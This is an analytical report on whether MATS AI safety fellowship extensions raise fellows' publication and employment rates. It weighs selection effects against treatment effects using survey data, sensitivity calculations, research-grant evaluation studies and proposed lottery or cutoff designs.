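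MATS asked alumni directly in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 answered. The selection analysis breaks down 106 of the answers by last phase, ten of them from the summer 2023 cohort. The other 96 are below, with fellows who stopped after the main phase first in each pair and extended fellows second:

| Cohort | Answers | At least one publication | AI safety organisation | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
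| 5 | 6 / 4 | 100% / 100% | 83% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| 6 | 11 / 12 | 64% / 83% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 67% |
| 7 | 10 / 20 | 70% / 75% | 100% / 90% | 80% / 70% |
| 8 | 15 / 18 | 40% / 33% | 100% / 94% | 87% / 100% |
| Together | 42 / 54 | 62% / 65% | 98% / 94% | 81% / 81% |

In the data as recorded, extended fellows were no more likely than others to work at an AI safety organisation or a frontier lab, but the frontier-lab column can't be right, most likely because of a coding error. It would mean that about four in five respondents worked at one of a handful of companies, and most of them at an AI safety organisation as well. It also lists all 18 respondents who continued after summer 2025 as working at a frontier lab, when they were still in the main phase or had just begun the extension.

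The column for AI safety organisations is also doubtful, because the commentary on the same page gives the share as "50–80%+", while every group in the table is at least 83%. Even if the column is accurate, it can't show much difference between two groups when nearly everyone answered yes. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to fill in the survey, and that its results are best read as an upper bound.

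Extended fellows reported publications only slightly more often than others, a much smaller gap than in the tracker. The gap is smaller mostly because the summer 2025 cohort's extension had barely begun. In the three older cohorts, 29 of the 36 extended fellows who answered had published something (81%), compared with 20 of the 27 others (74%). With so few answers, this difference is compatible with the tracker's 20-point gap and also with no gap.

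In the survey, 10 of the 12 extended fellows from summer 2024 had received funding after MATS, compared with 5 of the 11 who did not extend. The extended fellows had needed an outside grant to enter the extension, so some of them may have reported that grant. In the next cohort, 30% of each group had received funding.

### What alumni think helped

Alumni most often credited MATS with better research or technical skills (32 respondents), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and individual support from MATS staff (13). The commentary and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, a summary page on the site, both state instead that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. Counting a stronger CV and a mentor's reference together as credentials gives 51 mentions, more than skills received, but some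 people probably named both.

Alumni also cited skills most often in an older survey, which MATS ran in 2024. It received responses from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of those eligible. When asked how the programme had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% said it had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognise. Of the 72 respondents, 78% were working on alignment, either in an organisation or independently, and 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong.

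That survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers programmes that ended in 2023 or earlier and doesn't separate extended fellows from others. Unlike the later data, though, it covers whether respondents thought their research would have been published anyway. MATS reported that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme, but didn't say how many chose each answer. Others thought MATS had only brought the work forward, by one to six months (14% of alumni) or by more than six months (10%).

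## How much of the difference could selection explain?

MATS fellows who continue are about 20 percentage points more likely to have a paper than fellows from the same cohort who stop after the main phase. Selection could easily explain the whole gap in the two most recent cohorts, where the gap is smallest, but selection would have to be much stronger to explain the whole gap in summer 2024. A more exact estimate is hard to make because MATS hasn't published how well mentors' opinions of fellows predict who will publish.

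### Two possible outcomes for each fellow

Statisticians define a programme's effect by comparing two possible outcomes for each person. Let *Y*(1) be a fellow's outcome with an extension and *Y*(0) the outcome without one. Each outcome equals 1 if the fellow has at least one paper and 0 if they have none. The extension's effect on that fellow is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each fellow either continues or stops.

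Averages have the same problem. Let *D* be 1 for fellows who continue and 0 for those who stop, and let E[*Y* | *D*] be the average outcome in a group. The raw gap is

E[*Y*(1) | *D* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 0]

Adding and subtracting E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 1], the share of extended fellows who would have published anyway, splits the gap into two parts:

- treatment effect on those who continued: E[*Y*(1) | *D* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 1]
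- selection effect: E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 0]

Suppose that 80% of extended fellows publish and 60% of the others do, a gap of 20 points. If 70% of the extended fellows would have published without the extension, then the extension added 10 points and selection accounts for the other 10. If 80% would have published anyway, selection accounts for the whole gap. If only 55% would have, the extension added 25 points, which is more than the gap because the fellows selected were 5 points less likely than the others to publish without an extension.

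Even a perfect estimate of the extension's effect would apply only to the fellows who continued. The effect could be larger or smaller for the fellows whom MATS narrowly turns down.

### Two kinds of fellow who stop

MATS's publication table doesn't separate fellows who were rejected for the extension from those who never applied. If these two groups publish at different rates, the raw gap between fellows who continued and those who didn't depends on the relative size of the two groups.

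Suppose that refused fellows always publish at a rate of 50%, fellows who never applied at 70%, and extended fellows at 75%. These rates are invented, but the numbers of fellows are the ones that MATS reported, or estimates from them:

| Main phase | Not accepted | Never applied | Stopped fellows who publish | Raw gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, Summer 2023 | 8 | 27 | 65% | 10 |
| 5.0, Winter 2023-24 | 14 | 13 | 60% | 15 |
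| 8.0, Summer 2025 (estimate) | about 19 | about 4 | 53% | 22 |

The gap more than doubles, even though the extension is equally useful throughout. If the two invented rates were swapped, the gap would shrink from about 20 points to about 8. So a change in the raw gap from one cohort to the next is poor evidence that the extension has got better or worse.

### Reasons the gap may be too large

MATS selects extension fellows for qualities that lead to papers. It currently asks for "a strong research project" and a mentor's endorsement, and its job advertisement *Extension Program Manager* (2026) describes extended fellows as "selected from the strongest main-program fellows". After ten weeks, a strong project usually has some results, and a few are nearly papers. Fellows who met the NeurIPS deadline seven weeks into the 2024 extension had probably done a good part of the work before it began.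 Some of them could have finished without the extension, in their evenings or on a small grant. MATS counts a fellow as published if its tracker lists at least one paper, and it doesn't mention excluding papers that were almost complete when the extension began.

Fellows also select themselves. Someone who applies for six more months of research probably wants to write papers, while someone who has decided on engineering or government work has less reason to write them. The two could be equally able and still have very different publication records.

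MATS may also have more complete records of extended fellows' papers than of other fellows' papers. Extension staff are responsible for running surveys and tracking fellow outcomes, according to the same advertisement, and fellows who continue are in contact with them for at least six months longer than those who leave. Suppose MATS has recorded every extended fellow's papers but missed one in ten of the other fellows who published. The true publication rate for fellows who stopped would then be about 66% rather than the recorded 59.5%, and incomplete records would account for nearly 7 points of the gap.

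A smaller bias arises because MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* assigns people who take part twice to their latest cohort. Someone who stopped after summer 2024, was admitted again and then continued into the extension would count as an extended fellow of the later cohort. This method removes some of the most persistent people from the group that stopped, though there can't be many.

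### Reasons the gap may be too small

Some of the best fellows leave because they have a better option. Some return to a PhD, where they have a supervisor, colleagues and a strong incentive to publish. Others join a safety team that publishes regularly. If fellows like these make up much of the comparison group, extended fellows could look only slightly better than that group even if the extension helped them a lot.

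Excellent fellows who leave for jobs in unpublished research have the opposite effect, so the direction of the bias depends more on where the leavers go than on how good they are.

Shared papers also make the gap smaller. When two fellows start a project together and only one continues, that fellow may finish the paper and put both names on it. The tracker then counts the fellow who stopped as published, even though the paper was finished during the other's extension. MATS hasn't reported how often this happens.

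Extended fellows from the summer 2025 cohort have had little time to publish the results of their longer projects, and any with a full year were still working on them when MATS compiled the table. But fellows who stopped may also catch up, since some have to finish their papers alongside a job or a degree.

Finally, some fellows who don't continue get similar support from a mentor's employer or a grant, so the raw gap compares the MATS extension with whatever else fellows could find. That comparison is reasonable for a funder deciding whether to pay for extensions, because those alternatives would still exist.

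### How strong would selection have to be?

Most of these biases have no published size, so they can't be added up. A sensitivity calculation can instead show how strong selection would need to be to produce the whole gap if the extension had no effect. The example below uses round numbers close to the real ones, with 60% of fellows publishing without an extension and 80% with one.

We can convert a difference in publication rates into standard deviations by assuming that every fellow has a propensity to publish, that these propensities follow a bell curve in each group, and that a fellow publishes if their propensity is above some threshold. If 60% of one group publish, that group's average propensity is 0.25 standard deviations above the threshold. If 80% of the other group publish, its average is 0.84 above. The two averages are therefore 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 standard deviations apart.

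**Finding how far selection separates the groups.** Imagine a score that sums up everything that decides who continues, including the fellow's own wishes, the mentor's opinion, the reviews, visas and luck. The top 61% continue, which is the share in the publication table (179 of 295). If the score follows a bell curve, the difference between the two groups' averages is

φ(*c*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share who continue and φ(*c*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. That gives 0.384 / (0.61 × 0.39) ≈ 1.61 standard deviations. Fellows who continue average 0.63 above the cohort's mean score, and those who stop average 0.98 below it.

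**Connecting the two.** If the score and the propensity to publish have a correlation of *r*, a fellow one standard deviation higher on the score will on average be *r* standard deviations higher in propensity. Selection then puts the groups 1.61*r* apart in propensity. To explain the whole gap,

1.61*r* = 0.59, so *r* ≈ 0.37

A more exact calculation gives a correlation of 0.35, because splitting a cohort by the score leaves slightly less variation within each group than in the whole cohort. This correlation is not very strong. Of two fellows picked at random, the one with the higher selection score also has the higher propensity to publish about 61% of the time.

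Weaker selection would still explain part of the gap:

| Correlation between selection score and propensity to publish | Extended fellows who would have published anyway | Treatment effect left (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 54% | 26 |
| 0 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 14 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 3 |
| 0.35 | 80% | 0 |

The negative correlation in the first row is what would result if job offers and PhDs removed more likely authors than MATS refused.

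Cohorts differ a lot in how much selection they would need. These figures come from applying the exact version to the counts in the publication table:

| Cohort | Raw gap (points) | Correlation that would explain all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Winter 2023-24 | 22 | 0.37 |
| 6, Summer 2024 | 32 | 0.65 |
| 7, Winter 2024-25 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 8, Summer 2025 | 15 | 0.22 |

For cohorts 7 and 8, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough to explain the gap. Summer 2024 would need a correlation of 0.65, so the people and chance events that determine who gets an extension would have to sort fellows far better than anything MATS has measured. Either the extension helped that cohort or the measured gap is too large by chance. If the true gap were 15 points, the bottom of its likely range, a correlation of under 0.3 would explain it. The tracker may also be missing about 20 fellows from that cohort.

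The average gap across all four cohorts is also uncertain, with a likely range of 9 to 31 points. For selection to explain the gap, the correlation would have to be about 0.15 if the gap is 9 points and about 0.6 if it is 31.

### What predicts who will publish?

Research plan scores could not have produced the gap by themselves. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the rank correlation between these scores and whether a fellow later published was 0.08 for MATS 7.0 (76 fellows), −0.03 for 8.0 (100) and 0.04 for 9.0 (87). The correlations with the number of papers are just as small. These figures are very close to zero, although the commentary calls them "modest but generally positive".

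These correlations can't be compared directly with 0.35, because they concern a yes-or-no outcome. A correlation with whether someone published is lower than the correlation with their underlying propensity to publish. Correcting for this raises the correlations for the first two cohorts by about a third, so 0.08 becomes roughly 0.11. If MATS had selected on plan scores alone, a correlation of 0.11 would account for about 7 of the 20 points. The best case for plan scores comes from a main phase for which MATS didn't name the plan review as a criterion. In 8.0, when it did, the correlation was slightly negative.

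Each of these correlations could be off by about 0.2 in either direction. The average correlation over all three main phases is about 0.02, with a likely range of −0.10 to 0.15. The top of that range is about 0.2 after correction. A correlation that high would fall well short of explaining the average gap, but it would be enough to explain the gap for cohorts 7 and 8. The 9.0 figure adds little evidence because few fellows from that main phase had published anything by May 2026.

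MATS fitted models that predict publication from applicants' coding test scores, education and background, and, for the 8.0 and 9.0 cohorts, reviewers' scores. The models had AUCs (areas under the curve) between 0.72 and 0.78. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random fellow who published higher than one who didn't, so random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A true AUC of 0.75 would imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the predictions and the propensity to publish. That would be more than enough to explain the average gap if the same qualities also decided who continued.

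But MATS tested each model on the fellows it had used to fit it. With enough predictors and few people, a model can find patterns in pure noise. If *k* meaningless predictors are used for *n* people, a linear model will on average appear to explain *k* / (*n* − 1) of the variation. With five predictors and 42 people, that is 12%, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.71. MATS appears to have used five predictors for 6.0 and 7.0 and nine for 8.0 and 9.0:

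| Main phase | Fellows | With a paper | AUC | MATS's 95% range | Rough AUC from meaningless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.75 |

The models did about as well as they would have done with random numbers as inputs, or worse. MATS warns that the AUCs are probably optimistic, but this calculation suggests they are hardly evidence that application features predict publishing. Some features may well predict it, most obviously a record of earlier papers, which MATS found contributed most to the models for 8.0 and 9.0. To show this convincingly, MATS would need to test its models on fellows whose data wasn't used to build them.

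The sample is well suited to studying selection, whether or not MATS intended this. For cohorts 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0, its size almost exactly matches the number of fellows who stopped after the main phase. Those fellows had no MATS extension, so their results show who publishes without one. Unfortunately, there are very few of them.

### The missing number

The correlation between mentors' ratings and later publication would be the most useful, since mentors know the fellows' work best and decide whom to endorse. MATS lists 31 analyses on its site, including several on what predicts mentors' ratings and one on what predicts publication, but none that relates the ratings to publication.

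MATS could probably calculate the correlation between mentors' ratings and publications in an afternoon, because it has already matched plan scores to both for nearly the same people. The correlation would be most informative among fellows who stopped after the main program, because in a group that included fellows who continued, a high rating could lead to an extension and the extension to a paper. MATS would need to correct for the range of ratings, which is probably narrower among fellows who stopped.

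MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* provides some indirect evidence. It reports that application data explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings for MATS 7.0, 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0, with 55 to 67 fellows each time. The usual correction for the number of predictors reduces these figures to about 0%, 24% and 12%. So in 8.0 and 9.0, mentors partly favoured fellows whose applications had looked strong. According to MATS, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records consistently predicted both mentors' ratings and later papers. If so, mentors tend to endorse people who were likely to publish anyway, though the link to later papers comes from the same weak models.

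Mentors' opinions would probably need to be quite accurate to explain the average gap, because many other things affect who continues. Suppose mentors' ratings correlate at 0.4 with the propensity to publish and at 0.6 with the overall selection score. If nothing else in the score is related to publishing, the score's correlation with the propensity is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Selection would then explain about 14 of the 20 points, leaving about 6 for the extension. It would also explain the entire gap for cohorts 7 and 8.

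Those two values are guesses, but they don't seem extreme. A mentor knows whether the experiments are working and whether the fellow can write, and both strongly affect whether a paper appears within a year. But mentors endorse most fellows, so their opinions may be more useful for identifying a few weak projects than for ranking the rest.

### A comparison from before the extension

The 8.1 extension can't have caused any difference between the groups in MATS's alumni survey from July to September 2025. MATS (2025) scheduled the summer main phase for 16 June to 22 August, and MATS says that extensions typically begin about two weeks later, so the 8.1 extension would have started around 5 September. MATS hasn't published the exact date, but its application notice for the next cohort, which closed on 2 October, already gave the number of summer fellows who were continuing.

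Anyone from 8.1 who answered the survey had either not started the extension or had been in it for less than four weeks, which is too short for the extension to have produced a paper. If the extended group was already ahead, the difference must come from selection or chance.

In the MATS survey, 6 of the 18 respondents who continued reported a publication (33%), compared with 6 of the 15 who stopped (40%). For papers at top conferences, the figures were 4 of 18 (22%) and 2 of 15 (13%). A selection effect would make the rate higher among those who continued. The likely range for that difference is −40 to 26 points for any publication and −17 to 35 points for top-conference papers. Both ranges include zero and the 15-point gap that the tracker later recorded for this cohort, so selection could explain none of the gap or all of it.

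Some respondents may also be in the wrong group. About 65% of the fellows who stopped appear to have answered the survey, compared with 24% of those who continued. It would be odd for people who had left to reply so much more often. One possible explanation is that MATS's records still listed some respondents under 8.0 although they went on to extend, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

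The survey tests the extension better for earlier cohorts, though the sample is still small. MATS planned the 7.1 extension for 14 April to 2 August 2025, so those fellows had just finished or were about to finish when surveyed. Six of the 20 who responded (30%) reported a paper at a top conference, the same share as among the 10 respondents from their cohort who had not continued. In cohorts 5, 6 and 7 combined, 15 of 36 extended fellows (42%) and 11 of 27 others (41%) reported one. With so few people, the true difference could still be 25 points in either direction.

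These figures seem to conflict with the claim in MATS's advertisement that extended fellows "typically have at least one publication at a major ML conference" by the end. Fellows in 7.1 had only four months, and those in today's longer extensions may do better. But acceptance decisions often come months after submission, so a fellow could submit a strong paper and still not have it accepted by the last day.

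### Jobs need a separate calculation

Selection works differently for jobs than for papers, because a mentor who endorses a fellow can also influence employers directly through a reference, but can't get a paper accepted just by thinking well of its author.

Fellows also meet many of their contacts before the extension starts. In MATS's older survey of alumni from the first four programmes, 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme and 54% a mentor or adviser. The survey didn't separate the two phases, but the main phase has more events and more people in one place. An extension can deepen these relationships and add new ones, particularly for fellows who move to a different office.

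Job offers create a strong bias in the opposite direction, because getting a job is a reason not to extend. In an invented cohort of 100 fellows, 25 stop after the main phase. Ten of them stop because they already have a job in AI safety, and 8 of the other 15 find one within a year, so 18 of the 25 (72%) end up with one. Suppose that 72% of the 75 extended fellows also have a job in AI safety a year later, which makes the raw gap zero. If the extended fellows would otherwise have found jobs at the same rate as the 15 who stopped without one (53%), the extension would have added 19 percentage points despite the lack of a raw gap.

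So the lack of an employment gap in the 2025 survey isn't good evidence that extensions don't help people find jobs. It isn't evidence that they do, either, because MATS may have refused extensions to many of the 15 fellows who stopped without a job, and those fellows could have had worse prospects from the start.

An extension also delays entry to work. A fellow who continues for six months before looking for a job has had six months less to search than one who left, or twelve months less with a one-year extension. There may also be a drawback for those who want engineering jobs. One earlier alumnus told MATS that he would plausibly have improved more as an engineer if he had stayed in his previous job.

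The date of the comparison therefore matters as much as the choice of comparison group. Six months after the main phase, few extended fellows will have permanent jobs because most will have only just finished their extensions. If MATS instead measures six months after each fellow's last phase, extended fellows get six extra months to mature and make contacts. A fixed date of perhaps two years after the main phase would be fairer, since even fellows with year-long extensions would then have had a year to find work.

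The definition of success can also determine the result. MATS's advertisement lists "continuing into further research" among the next career steps that fellows have typically secured by the end of an extension, alongside jobs, academic positions and founding an organisation. Under that definition, a second extension and a permanent job count equally as successes.

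## What do studies with better comparison groups find, and could one be run here?

Economists and sociologists have studied research grants using better comparison groups than those in any published study of an AI safety fellowship. Many funders keep review scores for every applicant, so researchers can compare people who barely won a grant with people who barely missed one. Most of these studies find that early support leads to more funding later. Estimates of its effect on publications range from nothing to about 20% more papers. No AI safety fellowship seems to have been studied this way, but MATS has enough applicants to run a study that would detect a large effect within a few years.

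### Comparing applicants on either side of a line

Regression discontinuity compares applicants who scored just above a funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. Suppose a panel marks applications out of 100 and funds everyone who scores 70 or more. Applicants with 90 probably differ a lot from applicants with 50, but those with 71 are nearly the same as those with 69, and a slightly different panel might have swapped them. If applicants with 71 go on to publish much more than those with 69, the grant is the most likely reason.

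Let *S* be the score, *c* the funding line and *Y* the later outcome. The effect at the line is

lim(*s*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*] − lim(*s*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*]

The first term is the average outcome just above the line, and the second is the average just below it.

The jump in publication rates at the funding cutoff can be much smaller than the raw gap between funded and refused applicants. In an invented example, the cutoff is a score of 70, an unfunded applicant's chance of publishing in per cent is their score minus 10, and a grant adds 8 percentage points. If refused applicants have an average score of 60 and funded applicants have an average score of 80, then 50% of refused applicants and 78% of funded applicants publish. The raw gap is 28 points, compared with a jump of 8 points at the cutoff.

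The method fails if reviewers nudge favoured applicants over the line, or if something else also changes at the line. When staff can overrule the scores, researchers use a version called fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of getting funded. For example, if the publication rate rises by 4 percentage points at a line where the chance of funding rises from 30% to 80%, the estimated effect of funding is 4 / 0.5 = 8 percentage points.

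The result applies only to marginal applicants, who matter most when a programme decides how many extensions to fund.

### Researchers who just won or just missed

The grants most like an extension are postdoctoral fellowships from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, because they pay people who are already trained to do more research under a supervisor. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied everyone who applied for one between 1980 and 2000. They estimated that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Ordinary regression and regression discontinuity gave similar estimates.

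These fellowships also seem to help people stay in research. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) looked at applicants from 1996 to 2008 and estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. For the R01, the NIH's standard grant for independent researchers, the increase was 4.6 to 6.1 points.

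The cleanest funding line is in the Netherlands, where the national research council gave grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs strictly in order of score. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers:

| Later outcome | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
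| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants than applicants who narrowly missed out. But publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, showed no jump at the funding cutoff. The grant therefore seems to have improved people's careers without improving their research by these measures.

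Part of the winners' advantage came from applying more often. Of those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44% of narrow winners got one, compared with 25% of near misses. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for 5 of the 16 points, or about 8 if calculated with the winners' success rate.

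A much larger replication found a smaller effect. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) collected 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of applicants who won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. On these figures, selection explained roughly three quarters of the raw gap.

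Traag and colleagues also disagree with Bol and colleagues' explanation, which was that reviewers favoured earlier winners. In the replication, earlier winners were more likely to apply again (36% against 29% after five years), but their review scores were no higher.

### Why losing can look like an advantage

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Among those who stayed active in the NIH system, both groups published about the same number of papers over the next ten years, but the near misses' papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

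A near miss also led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system, so the near misses who remained may have been the stronger ones. For example, two groups of 100 researchers might each start with 50 strong and 50 weaker members. If all the winners stay and 12 near misses leave, 10 of them weaker, the remaining near misses are 55% strong (48 of 88) while the winners are still 50% strong, even though nobody improved as a result of failing.

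Wang and colleagues tested this by removing enough narrow winners with poor records to equalise the dropout rates, and the near misses still did better. They concluded that an early setback probably does make some researchers better. But Traag and colleagues used a simulation to show that this test can fail when near misses continue only if their papers are doing well and narrow winners continue regardless. When they counted everyone near the line, including people who never applied again, citation impact was about the same in both groups, which makes selection the more likely explanation.

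The same mistake would be easy to make with MATS alumni. If fellows who were refused an extension stay in AI safety only when their research is going well, comparing only alumni who still work in the field would make the extension look useless or even harmful.

### Studies without a clear line

When there is no usable cutoff, researchers can instead reweight the two groups until their recorded characteristics match. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) did this with applicants to Britain's Medical Research Council from 2006 to 2016. It compared 814 applicants who had reached the final stage, half of whom won funding, after balancing the groups on age, earlier publications, earlier funding and similar characteristics. Winners later had more research income, but no more publications or citations.

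Women who won the award were cited more than women who didn't, while men showed no such effect. The difference between the two estimates is only borderline significant. It may still be real, since many of the women interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award and valued the protected time.

Reweighting can't remove differences that the data don't record, such as how good the panel thought the proposal was. Stavropoulou and Viney also left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere. They were probably among the strongest of the rejected applicants, so leaving them out would tend to make the award look more useful. A study of MATS should include fellows who are refused an extension but find other funding.

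Grants for young Russian medical researchers had no effect on articles, citations or completed doctoral dissertations, according to *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*. When combined with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, the Russian results show a small effect, which the paper attributes to the development of researchers who were already publishing a lot before winning a grant.

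### Mentoring schemes and longer awards

An extension provides a mentor as well as money, so studies of mentoring are relevant too. *The Long-Run Impacts of Mentoring Underrepresented Minority Groups in Economics* (Antman, Qu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an American Economic Association scheme for PhD students and new PhDs. It compares 51 participants with 87 similar economists who hadn't taken part. The two groups did not clearly differ in papers or citations, but participants were 19.7 percentage points more likely to have a tenured or tenure-track job.

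That result is only weakly significant, and Antman and her co-author Logan had both helped to direct the scheme. The sample includes only people with a Google Scholar profile, and participants were more likely to have one. If the scheme encouraged people to create profiles, the two groups differ in ways that the analysis can't correct. Antman and colleagues recommend assigning people at random where possible, and otherwise choosing a comparison group at the outset and tracking both groups.

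Evidence on the length of support is even thinner. Thomson Reuters' *Outcome Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute’s (NCI) Innovative Molecular Analysis Technologies* (2013) compares two-year with three-year grants among 30 awards for cancer technology. The typical grant did about equally well in both groups, but among the least productive quarter of each group, the three-year grants published more. That would make sense if extra time mainly helps slow projects. However, nobody assigned the lengths at random, and the groups were tiny.

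*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* summarizes earlier research that found no association between longer postdocs and better academic jobs. But people who can't find a job often stay in a postdoc longer, which could hide a benefit from the extra time. The same problem will affect any comparison of MATS fellows who take six months with those who take twelve.

### How much of this applies to a six-month extension?

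The studies may disagree about publications because rejected applicants went on to do different things. Those who narrowly missed the Dutch grant mostly stayed in academia, where they could keep publishing without it. A fellow who is refused a MATS extension may have to stop the project. An extension could therefore have a larger effect on publications than most of these grants, even though it costs far less.

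The extension could affect careers less than a national grant does. Winning a grant sets someone apart from their peers, but every MATS fellow already has the programme's name on their CV after the main phase, and most of them extend. Employers may therefore see little difference between fellows who extended and those who didn't.

The grant studies follow people for five to sixteen years, long enough for a slower researcher to catch up. In AI safety, a paper published six months earlier might get a fellow a job before the hiring round closes, or answer a question while people still care about the model it concerns. The paper might also be obsolete within two years. A study should therefore measure both how soon fellows publish and how much they have published later on.

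Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good ones don't give up. Without needing a study, MATS could tell fellows who are refused an extension how close they came and point those who narrowly missed to other funders, at almost no cost.

### How many fellows would a study need?

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of fellows needed in each group is about

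*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who publish without and with an extension. To detect a rise from 60% to 80%:

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 ≈ 78, or about 80 fellows per group

To detect a rise from 60% to 70%:

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353, or about 350 fellows per group

Halving the effect more than quadruples the required sample size. The first figure is optimistic because it assumes that the whole raw gap of about 20 points is a treatment effect. If selection explains 12 of those points, detecting the remaining rise from 60% to 68% would take about 560 fellows per group.

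MATS refuses roughly 20 fellows per cohort and now runs three cohorts a year. It would take four cohorts to accumulate 80 refusals and 18 cohorts, or six years, to accumulate 350. The next table compares three possible designs, assuming that 100 fellows in each cohort apply to extend and 80 get in:

| Design | Fellows compared | Effect estimated | Cohorts needed, 60% v 80% | Cohorts needed, 60% v 70% |
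|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | all 100 applicants | an extension, for fellows at the line | 5 | 22 |
| Lottery | the 20 refused and the 20 weakest accepted | an extension, for marginal fellows | 4 | 18 |
| Random length | the 80 who continue | six more months, for fellows who extend | 2 | 9 |

These are minimums, since some fellows will turn down a place or lose touch. If the lottery ran over four cohorts and outcomes were measured two years after each main phase, the results would be available about three years after the first draw.

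### Using the scores MATS already has

A cut-off study would change the programme least. Before deciding who gets an extension, MATS would need to combine its mentors' ratings and research scores into one score and set the cut-off. It would also need to record every exception.

Before doing any of this, MATS could plot the share of past applicants who continued at each score. Past cohorts may already provide a usable natural experiment if that share jumps at some score, but not if it rises smoothly or hardly at all.

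MATS couldn't copy the Dutch study directly. Bol and colleagues compared the two applicants nearest the cutoff on each side, and had many competitions to draw on. With two fellows per side per cohort, MATS would need 40 cohorts, or more than 13 years, to reach 80 per group. So it would also have to include applicants further from the cutoff, and estimate how publishing rises with the score.

That makes the study larger, because fellows with high scores are also the ones who get extensions, and it is hard to separate the two. If scores follow a bell curve and publishing rises with them in a straight line, a cut-off study needs

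0.25 / (*p*(1 − *p*) − φ(*c*)²) = 0.25 / (0.16 − 0.078) ≈ 3.1

times as many people as an even lottery, where *p* is the share accepted (80%) and φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at the line. The 160 people in the lottery become about 490. If the true relationship is curved, MATS would need more.

The ethical objection is that a fixed cutoff can exclude a fellow whose mentor knows the score is wrong. MATS could address this by allowing exceptions, as long as staff record them at the time. The fuzzy version of the method can handle a modest number of exceptions. When they apply, before they know the result, fellows should also consent to the use of their scores.

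### Drawing lots among marginal applicants

In a lottery, MATS would still accept its strongest 60 applicants, then fill the last 20 places by random draw from the remaining 40. Apart from the extension, the 20 who were drawn and the 20 who weren't would differ only by chance, so MATS could compare them without assuming anything about how scores relate to publishing.

The draw would have to exclude fellows whose mentors won't continue with them. MATS hasn't published how often this happens. If half of the refused fellows had no willing mentor, the draw would have 20 entrants for 10 places, and the smaller version of the study would take eight cohorts instead of four.

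Fellows who lose the lottery may also find similar support elsewhere. If one in five does, and that support helps them as much as a MATS extension would, the difference between the groups would shrink from 20 points to 16, and the study would need about 125 fellows per group instead of 80. MATS should still compare fellows by the group the lottery assigned them to, because moving the resourceful ones who lost into the extension group would bring back the selection that the lottery removed.

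When fellows work together, MATS could randomize whole teams instead of individuals, so that teammates who share a paper are not split between the groups being compared. The study would then need more fellows.

Luck already plays a large part in who gets an extension near the cutoff, where reviewers and mentors barely agree on who is better. A lottery would give out the same number of extensions and give every fellow near the cutoff the same chance. Many fellows will object that luck shouldn't decide who continues. A lottery would be unfair if MATS had good information about which marginal fellows would benefit most, but it has published no evidence that it does. There is a precedent in economics, where researchers randomised places in CeMENT, a mentoring scheme for women.

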